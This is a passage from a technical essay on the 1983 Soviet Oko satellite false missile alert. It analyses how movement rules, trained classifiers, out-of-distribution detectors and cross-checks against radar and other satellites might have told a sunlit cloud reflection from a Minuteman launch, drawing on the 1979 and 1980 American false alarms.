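| Brightness over time | Appears suddenly, dims in the trough, brightens again | Usually changes over minutes | Yes |
| Movement | Climbs nearly 200 km before burnout | Drifts with the wind and stays below about 23 km | Probably |
| Spectrum | Strong where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide glow | That of sunlight, much stronger in visible light than in infrared | Only by comparing the infrared and visible pictures |
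| Shape | A point or short streak | Anything from one bright patch to a long bank | Only for large clouds |
| Duration | About three minutes | A couple of minutes to several hours | Yes, but slowly |

Comparing a source's brightness in two infrared bands would be an excellent test for a satellite that could measure both. Sunlight is about five times weaker at 4.3 micrometres than at 2.7, while hot carbon dioxide glows strongly at both. According to Postol, the United States tested a second infrared band on some of its satellites between 1975 and 1985, but there is no sign that Oko had one. Oko did have a visible-light channel, because its designers considered radar but chose television and thermal sensors, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *US-K and US-KMO constellations*. A cloud that reflected enough infrared to imitate a rocket should have been very bright in visible light. If the infrared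 and visible images lined up well enough, a program could have compared them, as the crew did by eye in 1983.

A spot that is still shining in the same place after four minutes can't be a Minuteman. Waiting four minutes uses a large part of the available warning time, though it is much less than the 23 minutes Petrov waited. But if a reflection from a cloud dimmed after two minutes, its duration wouldn't distinguish it from a missile.

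### The American filter

Telling a plume from a reflection was harder for the United States because its Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites looked down on the whole visible face of the Earth from geostationary orbit, so missiles often had sunlit cloud behind them. Each satellite spun once every ten seconds, sweeping a line of detectors across the Earth. Each reading covered a square about 1 km across.

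1. **Subtract the background.** A digital filter removes the part of the signal that varies slowly along the sweep and keeps sharp changes. Suppose that six neighbouring squares read 12, 12, 13, 25, 13 and 14. The background is about 13, so the fourth square keeps a value of 12 and the others drop to almost nothing.
2. **Apply a threshold.** If the threshold is 8, only the fourth square passes. Postol's slides show the on-board electronics discarding low readings and those that aren't local peaks, which cuts 34 million readings a second to about 22,000.
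3. **Compare scans.** A computer compares each surviving square with the same square ten seconds earlier and ten seconds later. The edge of a cloud can pass the first two steps as easily as a missile, but it will still be in the same square. A missile will usually have moved to another.
4. **Fit a track.** Computers on the ground look for detections arranged in space and time like a moving missile. They compare the brightness and position of each track with those of known missiles, and estimate the missile's type, launch point, launch time and heading.

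The third step works without an explanation of why a cloud is bright. It would remove a thunderhead, a mirror-like glint or a forest fire because none of them flies. That makes it a better candidate for the 1983 case than the sun-angle check, which depended on someone choosing the right angle in advance.

Postol's data rates are for the last generation of DSP satellites, which first flew in 1989, so they aren't evidence of what a computer could handle in 1983. But comparing a few bright squares with their earlier positions takes very little computing. Radar engineers had been using filters to pick out moving targets since the Second World War.

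### The same rule from Oko's angle

Oko's sideways view suits this test better than DSP's view from above. When a satellite looks down on a missile, part of the climb is motion towards the satellite, which barely shifts the missile's position in the image. At the top of its orbit, above Tunisia, an Oko satellite was almost exactly on Malmstrom's horizon, so it would have seen a missile side-on, with the whole climb visible.

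A Minuteman detected at about 12 km would climb nearly 190 km more in a little over two minutes, averaging about 1.5 km a second. In ten seconds it would cross several of Oko's 3 km squares, though fewer near the start, when it was slower. A cloud in a 50-metre-per-second wind would drift half a kilometre in that time. The satellite moved about 15 km in the same ten seconds, so the program would first have had to line up successive images. Oko's software presumably did something similar already, because it had to work out where a launch had come from.

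A rule written for Oko could have been stricter than the American one by requiring the spot to climb as well as move. With the satellite on the horizon, a missile would have been above 30 km within about 20 seconds of detection, higher than any ordinary cloud and with black space behind it. The rule would have been slower at other times in the satellite's watch. When the satellite was 12 degrees above the missile field's horizon, a missile had the Earth behind it until it reached about 150 km. The program would then have had to rely on movement across the Earth's disc.

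The supposed attack on 26 September came as a series of reports, and by Petrov's account the second siren sounded a minute after the first. If a different cloud caused each report, the rule would have tested five bright spots separately and found that none was climbing.

A tracking program could mistakenly join flashes from different clouds into one moving object. At a shallow angle, clouds farther from the satellite appear closer to the Earth's edge and therefore higher in the image, so a row of clouds lighting up from near to far could look like something rising. But with the satellite 5 degrees above the horizon, 100 km of ground looks like less than 9 km of height. To look like a Minuteman, the reflection would have had to jump from cloud to cloud at about 17 km a second and appear in nearly every scan. Flashes a minute apart wouldn't do that, and the apparent climb would stop at the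 edge of the Earth anyway.

A shimmering reflection is a greater concern because its apparent position can move. *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes sun glints in American weather satellite data that appear to wander, commonly because waves on water shift the brightest point. Ice cloud might produce the same effect if different parts of it brightened in turn. The simplest version of the American rule, "keep it if it moved", could let such a glint through. The glint would be much less likely to pass a rule that required several consecutive steps upwards.

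Oko's designers may already have included a movement test. Nobody has published the algorithm, and Petrov's recollection of nearly thirty checks doesn't establish what they measured. If Oko had such a test, the reflection passed it. The reflection may have moved, or the program may have aligned the images badly and attributed the satellite's motion to the target. A second movement test using the same faulty alignment would have produced the same error.

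Another check would have added no delay. Because Serpukhov-15 received the raw signal, a program could have checked the same spot in data from before the siren. A missile silo has no plume above it before launch, but a cloud that had just brightened enough to cross the threshold would probably have been nearly as bright 30 seconds earlier. DSP's ground stations could compare only signals that had passed the threshold on board, so they would have had less earlier data to check.

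Both checks must allow for how real missiles behave. A Minuteman would take about half a minute to pass through the trough, and a weak sensor might lose it there, so a gap in the track doesn't prove that the spot is a reflection. The program also shouldn't discard a whole region because it contains a bright, stationary cloud, since a missile could rise through the same patch of sky. As with the sun-angle check, the safest output would be a note on the alert, here "not climbing". If the spot began to climb, the program would withdraw the note within seconds.

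### Learning from examples

An engineer can write the climbing rule by hand. A trained classifier instead gets its rule from examples. Each example consists of inputs, such as peak brightness, duration and speed across the image, and a label that gives the right answer. The program begins with arbitrary settings, makes predictions and adjusts the settings to reduce its errors. In one of the simplest designs, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a number *z*, which it converts into a score between 0 and 1:

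score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Someone then chooses the score at which the siren sounds. A neural network computes *z* through many layers of such sums, but for a two-way choice the last step is often the same.

The closest public counterpart to the 1983 problem is a NASA project, which Smith and colleagues describe, to find bolides, or bright meteors, using the lightning detectors on two GOES weather satellites. A bolide moves in a straight line, usually brightens gradually and then fades abruptly, often in a fraction of a second. Lightning flickers and jumps around. A sun glint tends to last longer, sometimes with a smooth, symmetrical rise and fall in brightness.

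The team began with six hand-written filters, which produced almost 65,000 detections between September 2019 and November 2020. Only about 1.5% were known bolides. People had to sort through the detections, and the bolides they confirmed became training examples for a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It used nine inputs, and the team trained it on about 650 bolides per satellite, plus more than a million other events from one satellite and a quarter of a million from the other. With the classifier, the share of detections that were known bolides rose to 46% for one satellite and 41% for the other. It found nearly three-quarters of the known bolides, slightly more than the filters had.

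One of the classifier's inputs, the distance from the event to the point where the sun would glint, closely resembles the sun-angle check for Oko. By the classifier's own measure of importance, it accounted for only 2% of the total on one satellite and 3.5% on the other, while the curve fitted to the brightness over time accounted for over 30%. This suggests that how a signal behaves is usually more informative than where the sun is. But the team's main problem was lightning, and the sun's position might matter more where reflections are the main source of error.

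The meteor classifier missed over a quarter of the known events, and people still had to check the rest. That performance is good for detecting meteors but would be unacceptable for detecting missiles. The meteor researchers could also collect more examples every week.

Oko's engineers lacked enough examples to train a classifier to tell a rocket plume from a reflection. They had recordings of rocket launches, though probably few from the satellites' working positions, and none of a real attack. Recordings of reflections were just as scarce. Oko began limited operations in 1978, according to Podvig, but it had watched the missile fields only since 1981. Cosmos 1382, which launched in June 1982, had passed through two autumn equinoxes and one spring equinox before the false alert, and the second autumn equinox was only three days earlier. If the right kind of cloud was missing on those days,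 the satellite's recordings contained no example of the failure. The training data would then have included plenty of ordinary dark skies labelled "no launch", but no bright, sudden signals with that label.

The raw data reached the ground, so it could have been archived. If Oko transmitted at the 15 megabits a second implied by Forden and colleagues' estimate, a day of continuous watch would have produced about 160 gigabytes. Ground stations for the American Landsat satellites were recording data at a similar rate in the 1970s, so specialised tape machines could handle it. It would have been much harder to search the tapes for signals that had nearly triggered an alert, work out what had caused them and label them. There is no evidence that anyone did this before September 1983.

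### Confident about the unfamiliar

A classifier whose only categories are "launch" and "background" must assign every signal to one of them, even a signal that resembles neither. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs unlike the data used to build or train a system. It can label them "unfamiliar" without identifying them.

The classifier's own score often doesn't fall towards the middle when a signal is unlike the training data, so it can't reliably tell a reflection from a plume. Take a toy launch detector that uses brightness alone, with *z* = 2 × (brightness − 4). Suppose that the background never rises above 3 in the training data and test launches reach about 6. A test launch gets a score of 0.98. A reflection with a brightness of 10 gets 0.999994, although the training data contained nothing that bright. The score measures how far the signal lies on the "launch" side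 of the boundary, so an extreme reflection scores higher than a real launch. No one knows whether Oko's "highest" reliability rating worked like this, but it would explain why the alert was suspiciously clear.

Neural networks have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Training rewards them only for learning features that separate their training categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. They tested detectors that used the outputs of 14 image classifiers to judge whether a picture was unfamiliar. When set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the detectors also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

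Another common method measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, but it can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method separated dogs from the three classes the network was trained on barely better than chance, because its training had never required it to tell a dog from a cat. Larger networks learn more features and do better. But even with the largest network tested, which was trained on pictures from across the internet, any method using its features would still have an error of over 5% on a hard test.

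Engineers could also add a third category, "anything else", and train it on odd signals. For Oko these might have included auroras, forest fires and sensor faults. Li and colleagues found that this works only when the odd training examples resemble the ones that turn up later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It was then good at putting bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to its known categories. A classifier trained on auroras could likewise mistake a cloud for a rocket.

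The strong criticisms of these methods apply mostly to detectors that reuse what a classifier has learned. An Oko engineer could have chosen features based on physics, such as whether a bright spot was climbing. A spot that stayed at cloud height for 30 seconds would have been clearly different from recorded test launches.

A real mass attack would also look unfamiliar, because no one had ever recorded hundreds of Minutemen rising together. A detector that looked at the whole picture should have flagged such an attack even more strongly than five reflections. If the station treated "unfamiliar" as "false", it would have dismissed the event Oko was built to report. Examining each bright spot separately reduces this danger, because a single missile in a mass attack looks much like one on a test flight. But the station would still have to treat the flag as a caution, not as proof of a false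 alarm, because a new missile with a different fuel, or an old one launched through unusual weather, could also trigger it.

### What recent detectors can do

Researchers now have far better tools for finding small, faint, moving objects in infrared images, and much more data, though little of it shows missiles. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists 32 datasets of targets including ships, drones and aircraft. One has about 91,000 satellite images of manoeuvring aircraft and "missile spots".

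This dataset, IRSatVideo-LEO, combines real satellite images with simulated satellite motion. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) uses it and another dataset, NUDT-MIRSDT, to test a neural network that compares several frames at once. NUDT-MIRSDT contains 12,000 infrared images with artificial noise and disturbances. The table gives results for one version of the network and two older methods. TopHat is a simple filter for small bright spots in single images, and 4DISDT is a hand-designed method that uses several frames.

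| Method | Targets found, IRSatVideo-LEO | False pixels per million | Targets found, NUDT-MIRSDT | False pixels per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopHat | 27.5% | 3.26 | 15.4% | 70.20 |
| 4DISDT | 78.2% | 1.81 | 15.9% | 105.03 |
| FeedbackSTS-Det | 95.3% | 0.55 | 97.4% | 14.42 |

*Motion-Enhanced Nonlocal Similarity Implicit Neural Representation for Infrared Dim and Small Target* (2025) defines these percentages in the usual way. The detection rate is the number of targets found divided by all targets, and the false-alarm rate is the number of wrongly marked pixels divided by all pixels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.55 per million, a sensor that recorded a million pixels every 3.5 seconds would produce over 13,000 false pixels a day. A warning system couldn't raise an alarm for each one, and would need something like DSP's fourth step to find the few that formed a rising track. Tracking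 also makes the 5% of missed targets less serious, because a missile would appear in dozens of scans.

The test images may also be easier than the real task. *Na-IRSTD* (2026) reports that most existing datasets contain a considerable share of medium-sized targets, and that the average target in one simulated test set covers 31 pixels. Its own, harder dataset includes only targets smaller than 20 pixels, with a median of six. At 3 km per pixel, a Minuteman plume would often have filled less than one pixel. None of these datasets appears to have been built around clouds that look like missiles, so a high score on them is little evidence that a detector would have avoided Oko's error.

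Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle, even in orbit. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes neural networks smaller than one megabyte that look for fires in single-band infrared images on a satellite. A fire, like a missile plume, may be smaller than a pixel and extremely rare compared with the background, but fires happen often enough for researchers to collect real examples, which missile attacks do not.

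General-purpose AI models that accept pictures are a poor substitute for these specialised detectors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such models on 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Visual mistakes caused 73% of all wrong answers, chiefly misjudged positions, directions or paths, and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematics. The models also shared weaknesses, with 15 of the 18 failing the same version of one spatial question. The pictures showed everyday scenes rather than infrared scans, but a missile-warning officer would also need a model to judge position, path and number correctly.

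### Two verdicts

In 1983, a hand-written rule would probably have been able to tell a plume from a reflection. Engineers knew that missiles climb and clouds don't, the raw data was already at Serpukhov-15, and the program would have had only a few bright spots to follow. Given the satellite's position that night, the rule should have produced an answer within about half a minute. If that answer had only been added to the alert as a note, the rule would not have dismissed a real attack. The main doubt is whether Oko already had a similar rule that the reflection somehow passed. A trained classifier would have been much less likely to work. Simple statistical classifiers existed, but the method used to train most neural networks became widely known only in 1986, and no algorithm could have made up for the lack of example reflections.

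Present methods could very likely distinguish that night's signal from the launch of five Minuteman missiles, if the sensor was good enough to follow the bright spots from scan to scan. Forty years of recorded backgrounds would help especially with sunlit clouds. They would help less with a false signal from an unfamiliar cause, and published detection rates don't measure how often a modern network would classify such a signal as a launch with high confidence.

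## Checking one satellite against other sensors

A second sensor can show that the first is mistaken even if nobody knows why. If Oko reports five launches and a working radar that should by now be tracking the warheads detects nothing, the satellite is probably wrong. But detecting nothing is not evidence if the second sensor could not yet have detected an attack. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet radars could not have detected one for the first quarter of an hour.

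A sensor fusion program should therefore use a sensor's lack of detections as evidence only after establishing that the sensor was working and pointed the right way, and that a real attack would have had time to come into its view.

### Heat and radio echoes

The best sensor for checking a satellite's warning is one that the same disturbance can't fool. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors using different physical principles should confirm a warning. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe it as a fundamental feature of the American system, in which satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars track the object itself.

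Podvig describes a Soviet draft plan from 1972 that paired satellites with radars to provide a second layer based on different physics. The main Soviet warning radars of 1983 used radio waves 1.5 to 2 metres long, hundreds of thousands of times longer than the infrared that Oko detected, so a sunlit cloud could not have fooled them in the same way. Solar radio noise sometimes disturbed Soviet radars, but to produce a matching false alarm it would have had to resemble warheads on the same night that a reflection resembled their launch.

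### What each sensor should have detected, and when

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Montana to the Soviet Union. Podvig estimates that radars on a country's own territory give about 10 minutes' warning of such an attack, because the Earth's curvature hides the warheads until then. Forden and colleagues estimate up to 15 minutes for the Soviet radars. The radars should therefore have first detected the warheads 15 to 20 minutes after launch.

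| Minutes after launch | What a real attack should produce | What it means if nothing appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Nothing, because the air hides the plume from Oko | Nothing |
| 1 to 3 | An infrared signal | Strong evidence against an attack, if a satellite is in position |
| 3 to 15 | Nothing, because the engines are off and the radars can't see that far | Nothing |
| 15 to 20 | The first radar detections | Strong evidence against an attack, if a radar covers the warheads' path |
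| About 30 | Nuclear explosions | Conclusive |

The long gap in the middle was a weakness of the Soviet system. An infrared satellite cannot detect a Minuteman after its engines stop, so Oko could not have checked the supposed missiles again after about the third minute. The United States had a shorter gap because it had built radars in Greenland, Britain and Alaska. According to Podvig, these gave up to 20 minutes' warning of an attack from the north, so they could check a satellite's report about 10 minutes after launch.

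The Soviet Union's 1972 plan relied on over-the-horizon radars, which bounce radio waves off the upper atmosphere, to detect American missiles while their engines were still burning. Had these radars worked properly, they could have contradicted Oko almost at once. But they had serious technical problems and, according to Podvig, never played a significant part in the warning system.

Suppose the siren sounded at 00:15, a minute after the first reported launch. At 00:16, a fusion program could have shown the officers that the satellite report was "not yet confirmable" by radar, and that radar could test it between 00:29 and 00:34. The program would have belonged one level above Petrov, at the command post of the early-warning army, which received reports from the radar units as well as the satellites. Serpukhov-15 handled only satellites.

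The schedule would have stopped officers from treating the early lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, a short anniversary article, gives the lack of detections as one of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alert. If he telephoned his superiors two minutes after the alarm, as he told TASS, the radars would have detected nothing by then, even in a full-scale attack. He told the BBC that he realised 23 minutes after the alarm that nothing had happened. By that time, the radars should have detected any missiles in the directions they covered.

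Engineers could easily have specified this check before 1983. It would have made no judgement in the first 15 minutes, so it could not have dismissed a real attack in that time. But it would have been slow, and an answer at 00:34 would have left about 10 minutes before impact. That is enough if, as Podvig argues, the leadership intended to wait for explosions before ordering a launch, but very tight if it intended to launch on warning.

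The radars did not cover every direction either. Podvig's list of radar sites gives each antenna's bearing, which makes it possible to check particular flight paths. A missile from Malmstrom to Moscow would have crossed the sector that the radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border, watched. A missile from Malmstrom to the Soviet missile fields in the southern Urals would have passed close to the North Pole and outside that sector. The radar at Pechora, which later covered that approach, began operating only in 1984. If the radars had still detected nothing at 00:34, the program could have ruled out an attack on Moscow but not one on the Urals.

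### Was another Oko satellite watching?

Another Oko satellite could have provided a check within the first three minutes. It would have relied on the same physics but viewed Montana from a different angle, which could have protected against glare. Podvig considers this protection the main reason for spreading a full constellation over nine orbital planes. The satellites followed the same path over the ground and reached the highest point of their orbits 160 minutes apart. Each kept watch for six hours, from roughly three hours before that point to three hours after it.

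Podvig's launch table places the seven satellites working that September in planes 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 9. Cosmos 1382 was in plane 7, so the planes on both sides of it appear to have been empty. The nearest working satellites would have been more than five hours ahead or behind, and Cosmos 1382 would have been the only one watching when it was at the top of its orbit. Podvig does not draw this conclusion, which is inferred from his table and needs checking.

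The inference works only if the plane numbers follow the order of the orbits in space, which they do. Podvig's 1994 paper lists the direction of each satellite's orbit as an angle around the Earth's axis. Matching those satellites with the planes in the later table gives 342 degrees for plane 5, 27 for plane 6, 70 for plane 7 and 108 for plane 8, and the sequence continues round to 310 for plane 4. All the satellites are in order except two old ones that had drifted out of place.

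The same table has a different problem. It puts Cosmos 1317 in plane 9, but the launch times show that the satellite was in plane 8, directly behind Cosmos 1382. A rocket can reach a given orbital plane only when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site beneath that plane. This happens about four and a half minutes earlier each day, so a satellite's launch time indicates its plane. Cosmos 1317 was launched at 22:54 UTC on 31 October 1981. When Cosmos 1382 was launched 237 days later, a rocket bound for the same plane would have had to leave at about 05:08. Cosmos 1382 left at 02:28, which was 160 minutes too early for that plane but exactly right for the one before it.

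The same arithmetic moves Cosmos 1278 from plane 4 to plane 3. It agrees with the printed plane for the other 17 satellites launched towards these orbits from 1980 to 1983, so the two exceptions are probably errors in the table. The corrected list has one satellite in each of planes 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Planes 4 and 6 were empty. The Soviet Union had tried to fill them that year with Cosmos 1456 and Cosmos 1481, which failed.

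Cosmos 1382 was also probably not at the top of its orbit during the alert, contrary to what Forden and colleagues say. Its launch time and the slow drift of its orbit suggest that it reached the top at around 02:30 Moscow time, more than two hours after the alert. It could still have seen the missile fields at 00:15, but a different satellite would then have been the most likely to overlap with it.

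| Assumption | Other satellite in position at 00:15 |
|---|---|
| Planes as printed, Cosmos 1382 at the top of its orbit | None |
| Planes corrected, Cosmos 1382 at the top of its orbit | Cosmos 1317, about 20 minutes into its watch |
| Planes corrected, Cosmos 1382 at the top at 2.30 a.m. | Cosmos 1341, at the very end of its watch |

The last case is uncertain because an error of a few minutes would change whether Cosmos 1341 was in position. If each watch lasted eight hours, which is Podvig's estimate when he allows a slightly higher viewing angle, a second satellite was in position in both of the corrected cases. So Cosmos 1382 may have been the only satellite in position, but this is less likely than the printed plane numbers suggest.

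Nobody has reported what any other satellite recorded that night. If one was in position and recorded nothing, a program could have detected the disagreement within a minute. Seen from Malmstrom, the second satellite would have been roughly 20 to 55 degrees from Cosmos 1382 in the sky. That is far enough for a mirror-like reflection to reach one and miss the other, but ordinary light scattered by a cloud could have reached both.

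Comparing the two satellites' reports would have been harder than counting how many satellites had reported a launch. Podvig notes that the system could provide very little information about where a missile had started or where it was going. If both satellites reported a bright spot, the program might not have been able to determine whether they had detected the same one. With precise enough positions, it could have done a much better check by calculating the spot's height from the two lines of sight and identifying a source that stayed at 10 km as a cloud.

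### The picture on the monitor

The crew had one other source of evidence, the visual picture, and found no sign of a launch in it. The weight this deserved depends on how independent the picture was and whether it would have shown a real missile.

People looked at the picture themselves, so the faulty software's mistake could not affect what they saw. The picture probably also came through separate optics and detectors. Podvig refers to at least three detectors on each satellite, and assumes that the main one worked at 2.7 micrometres and the others at about 4.5 micrometres and in visible light. He thinks the designers included them to reduce false alarms.

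But the two channels shared everything else. The picture came from the same satellite, pointed in the same direction at the same moment, and reached the ground through the same station. If the satellite had been pointing slightly wrong, both channels would have been wrong. The sunlight that disturbed one channel would also have affected the other, though not necessarily in the same way, since a person might recognise a bright cloud that a program took for a rocket.

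It is harder to say whether the crew should have been able to see a missile. It was early afternoon in Montana, so any plume would have appeared among sunlit clouds until it rose above the Earth's edge. If the wide-angle picture showed the whole Earth on a screen with 600 lines, each line covered more than 20 km, and a rocket plume would have been a faint dot at best, though the same dot might have been obvious at night.

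The failure to see a missile was therefore some evidence against an attack, but nobody can say how much without knowing how real launches looked on those monitors. Oko had observed American test launches from California, so the Soviet military could have recorded how often operators saw a missile that the infrared sensor had detected. If they saw nine in ten by day, an empty picture would have been strong evidence against the alert, but if they saw one in ten, it would have been almost no evidence. Petrov needed that figure to weigh the empty picture, and a fusion program would have needed it too.

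### A second angle from 1984

In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546, which in May reached a geostationary position over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. It had the same basic design as the other Oko satellites, but from there it could watch the American missile fields all day. Podvig writes that the military kept at least one satellite there almost continuously from then on. A satellite in this position supported those in elongated orbits and reduced the harm when one of them failed.

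The geometry at Malmstrom shows why a second viewing angle helps. Seen from the base, the new satellite was due east and about 7 degrees below the horizon. The Earth's curve would have hidden any cloud above Malmstrom from the satellite, but a rising missile would have come into view at an altitude of about 55 km, with most of its powered climb still ahead. If Cosmos 1382 had reported a launch from Malmstrom and the geostationary satellite had detected nothing over the next two minutes, the report would have been very doubtful.

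The new satellite could produce its own false alerts, from clouds nearer to it or from the sun setting behind the missile fields. But these would usually come at different times from the other satellite's. Forden and colleagues say that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

Forden suggests that the Soviet Union added the geostationary satellites just to get this second angle, apparently in response to the 1983 alert. The timing fits, but the plan predates the alert. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, and its application gave 1982 as the start date for operations there. The position was originally meant for a newer system that could look straight down at the Earth. The false alert may have persuaded the military to launch an existing design instead of waiting for that system,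 but no document confirms this.

### When the attack is a test

The best evidence that cross-checking works comes from the United States. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet nuclear strike. One post was at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. According to Forden, Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning and at least 10 fighters took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president.

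The attack was simulated. Forden attributes it to a training tape. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, says that someone accidentally fed test data into the live warning computers. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned test of new software on a backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. All three accounts place the mistake in the computers that processed warnings, downstream of the sensors.

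When test data set off a false alarm at NORAD in 1979, officers found the error by checking the raw satellite data and contacting the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data was live for three minutes, and that within eight minutes of its appearance NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The raw data was decisive because, in a real attack, the satellites would already have detected hundreds of burning rockets. Serpukhov-15 also received raw data in 1983, but it came from the same sensor that had picked up the reflection, so checking it would have confirmed that something bright was there.

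A second American false alarm led to an explicit rule for cross-checking warnings. On 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater report that the false numbers appeared only on the line from NORAD, while the displays fed directly by the sensors showed nothing. The numbers also followed no plausible pattern and differed between command posts. A faulty chip had been replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's outgoing messages. Afterwards, the command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

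A computer could easily have applied that rule. It could also have checked the order of events, since satellites should detect a launch before any radar does. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launch. A program could have checked whether the satellites had detected a rocket engine first, but it would have had little time. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine missile off the Oregon coast, possibly the same one, which left a White House aide wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

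The Soviet alarm of January 1978 is a harder test for cross-checking, because the simulated Chinese attack came from a radar site's own computer, running in training mode. Asking that site for its data would have returned the same simulated missiles. Oko could not have shown whether the attack was real either, because it had only two working satellites, both in test positions. Podvig does not report how the army command centre found the mistake. It may have compared the report with another radar's, or someone may have telephoned the site.

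A more direct and reliable safeguard than comparing sensors would have been for the computer to mark every message it produced in training mode as an exercise, with a label that operators could not remove. A similar label on the calibration trajectory could have prevented the March 1979 alarm.

### Shared mistakes

Adding sensors helps much less if the same program processes their data. Serpukhov-15 processed the data from every Oko satellite, presumably with the same algorithm. If two satellites had each detected a sunlit cloud, the algorithm could have classified both as missiles, and a fusion program that counted the detections as independent would have wrongly raised its estimated probability of a launch. Similarly, the five launches reported on 26 September probably had a single cause, so a program should have treated them as little stronger evidence than one.

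The American command posts had a similar problem. According to Hart and Goldwater, only the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four main posts. The other sensors reported to NORAD alone, which passed on its analysis. For an attack that only those other radars could confirm, the four posts would have relied on one set of computers. Using different computers at each post also has a drawback. GAO later found that NORAD's computers and those of the other commands did not process data identically, so they could produce different results from the same data.

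Disagreement between sensors can also cause a real attack to be missed. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers who recognised the 1980 errors, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began while stray data was still confusing them. A rule that held back every alert until two sensors agreed would increase that risk. An enemy who knew the rule could block a warning by disabling just one type of sensor.

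In a real war, the second sensor might not survive long enough to confirm an attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles, which can arrive much sooner than land-based ones, could destroy a large part of the American ground sensors and command posts. The Soviet radars were just as exposed, and a Norwegian research rocket caused alarm in 1995 partly because of the fear that a single missile might be meant to blind them. So the program must never treat a radar that has stopped reporting as one that is working and detects nothing. Losing contact with Olenegorsk at 00:25 would have been a reason to take Oko's alert more seriously.

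Each sensor has to send regular messages confirming that it still works. Otherwise, its silence could mean either that it has detected no missiles or that it has failed. NORAD used this method on its lines to the other command posts, but its routine messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip changed those zeros. NORAD then gave the routine messages a different format, with no field for the number of missiles.

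## Judging whether a five-missile attack is plausible

Petrov also considered whether an enemy would have wanted to launch the attack Oko reported, which infrared and radar signals can't show. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, he recalled wondering why there were only five missiles, when he expected a first strike to involve hundreds. "You can do little damage with just five missiles," he said in another interview, which Forden quotes.

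His argument has four steps:

1. The United States would start a nuclear war only with a strike large enough to destroy most Soviet forces before they could fire back.
2. Such a strike would take hundreds of missiles.
3. Oko reported five.
4. The report was therefore probably wrong.

Five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles in silos in 1983. Each Minuteman missile carried one warhead or three, depending on the model, so five of them could have destroyed at most 15 silos. The remaining missiles and the missile submarines could have fired back.

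The first step is a belief about American intentions, which Petrov got from his superiors. According to Russia Matters, he had been through many briefings that described an American attack as massive. Podvig thinks it also helped that Soviet officers generally assumed nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made it easier to dismiss an alert that followed neither.

The United States might, in some circumstances, have fired only a few missiles. In January 1974 the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, publicly announced a policy of preparing limited nuclear strikes, and a presidential directive of 1980 kept such options. But they were mainly for a war already under way, so they did not make a five-missile attack in peacetime likely.

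A machine could not have learned from experience Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve many more missiles. Recordings of rocket plumes and reflections were scarce, and there were none of nuclear missile attacks because none had ever happened. The only two nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, used one bomb each, so a program trained on them would have learned that nuclear attacks are small. Someone would have had to supply the belief as a rule or through invented examples.

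### Oko's opposite rule

Oko's warning already depended on the number of reported launches, but more launches made it more serious, whereas Petrov took the number as a reason to doubt the attack. He told the BBC that the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike" as more reports came in.

The terminal in the photographs published in 2012 follows the same logic, with levels of "single target", "group of targets" and "massive launch". The photographs show a later installation, but if the 1983 software had these levels, five launches would presumably have been a "group of targets". Podvig treats the levels as examples of how the Soviet system graded alarms, and thinks a "massive launch" alarm may have gone up the chain automatically, with lower command centres evaluating it afterwards.

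Oko's rule was reasonable because a larger attack would do more damage and, if false detections occur independently, five within minutes are much less likely than one. It probably failed because all five detections had the same cause.

Petrov's reasoning produces a different order, in which the middle level is the least believable, though not the least dangerous. One missile might be an accident and hundreds might be a first strike, but five are rather many for an accident and far too few for a first strike. An unauthorised launch of five was still conceivable because each Minuteman launch crew controlled ten missiles, although the safeguards normally required a second crew to agree.

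### Three ways to automate the judgement

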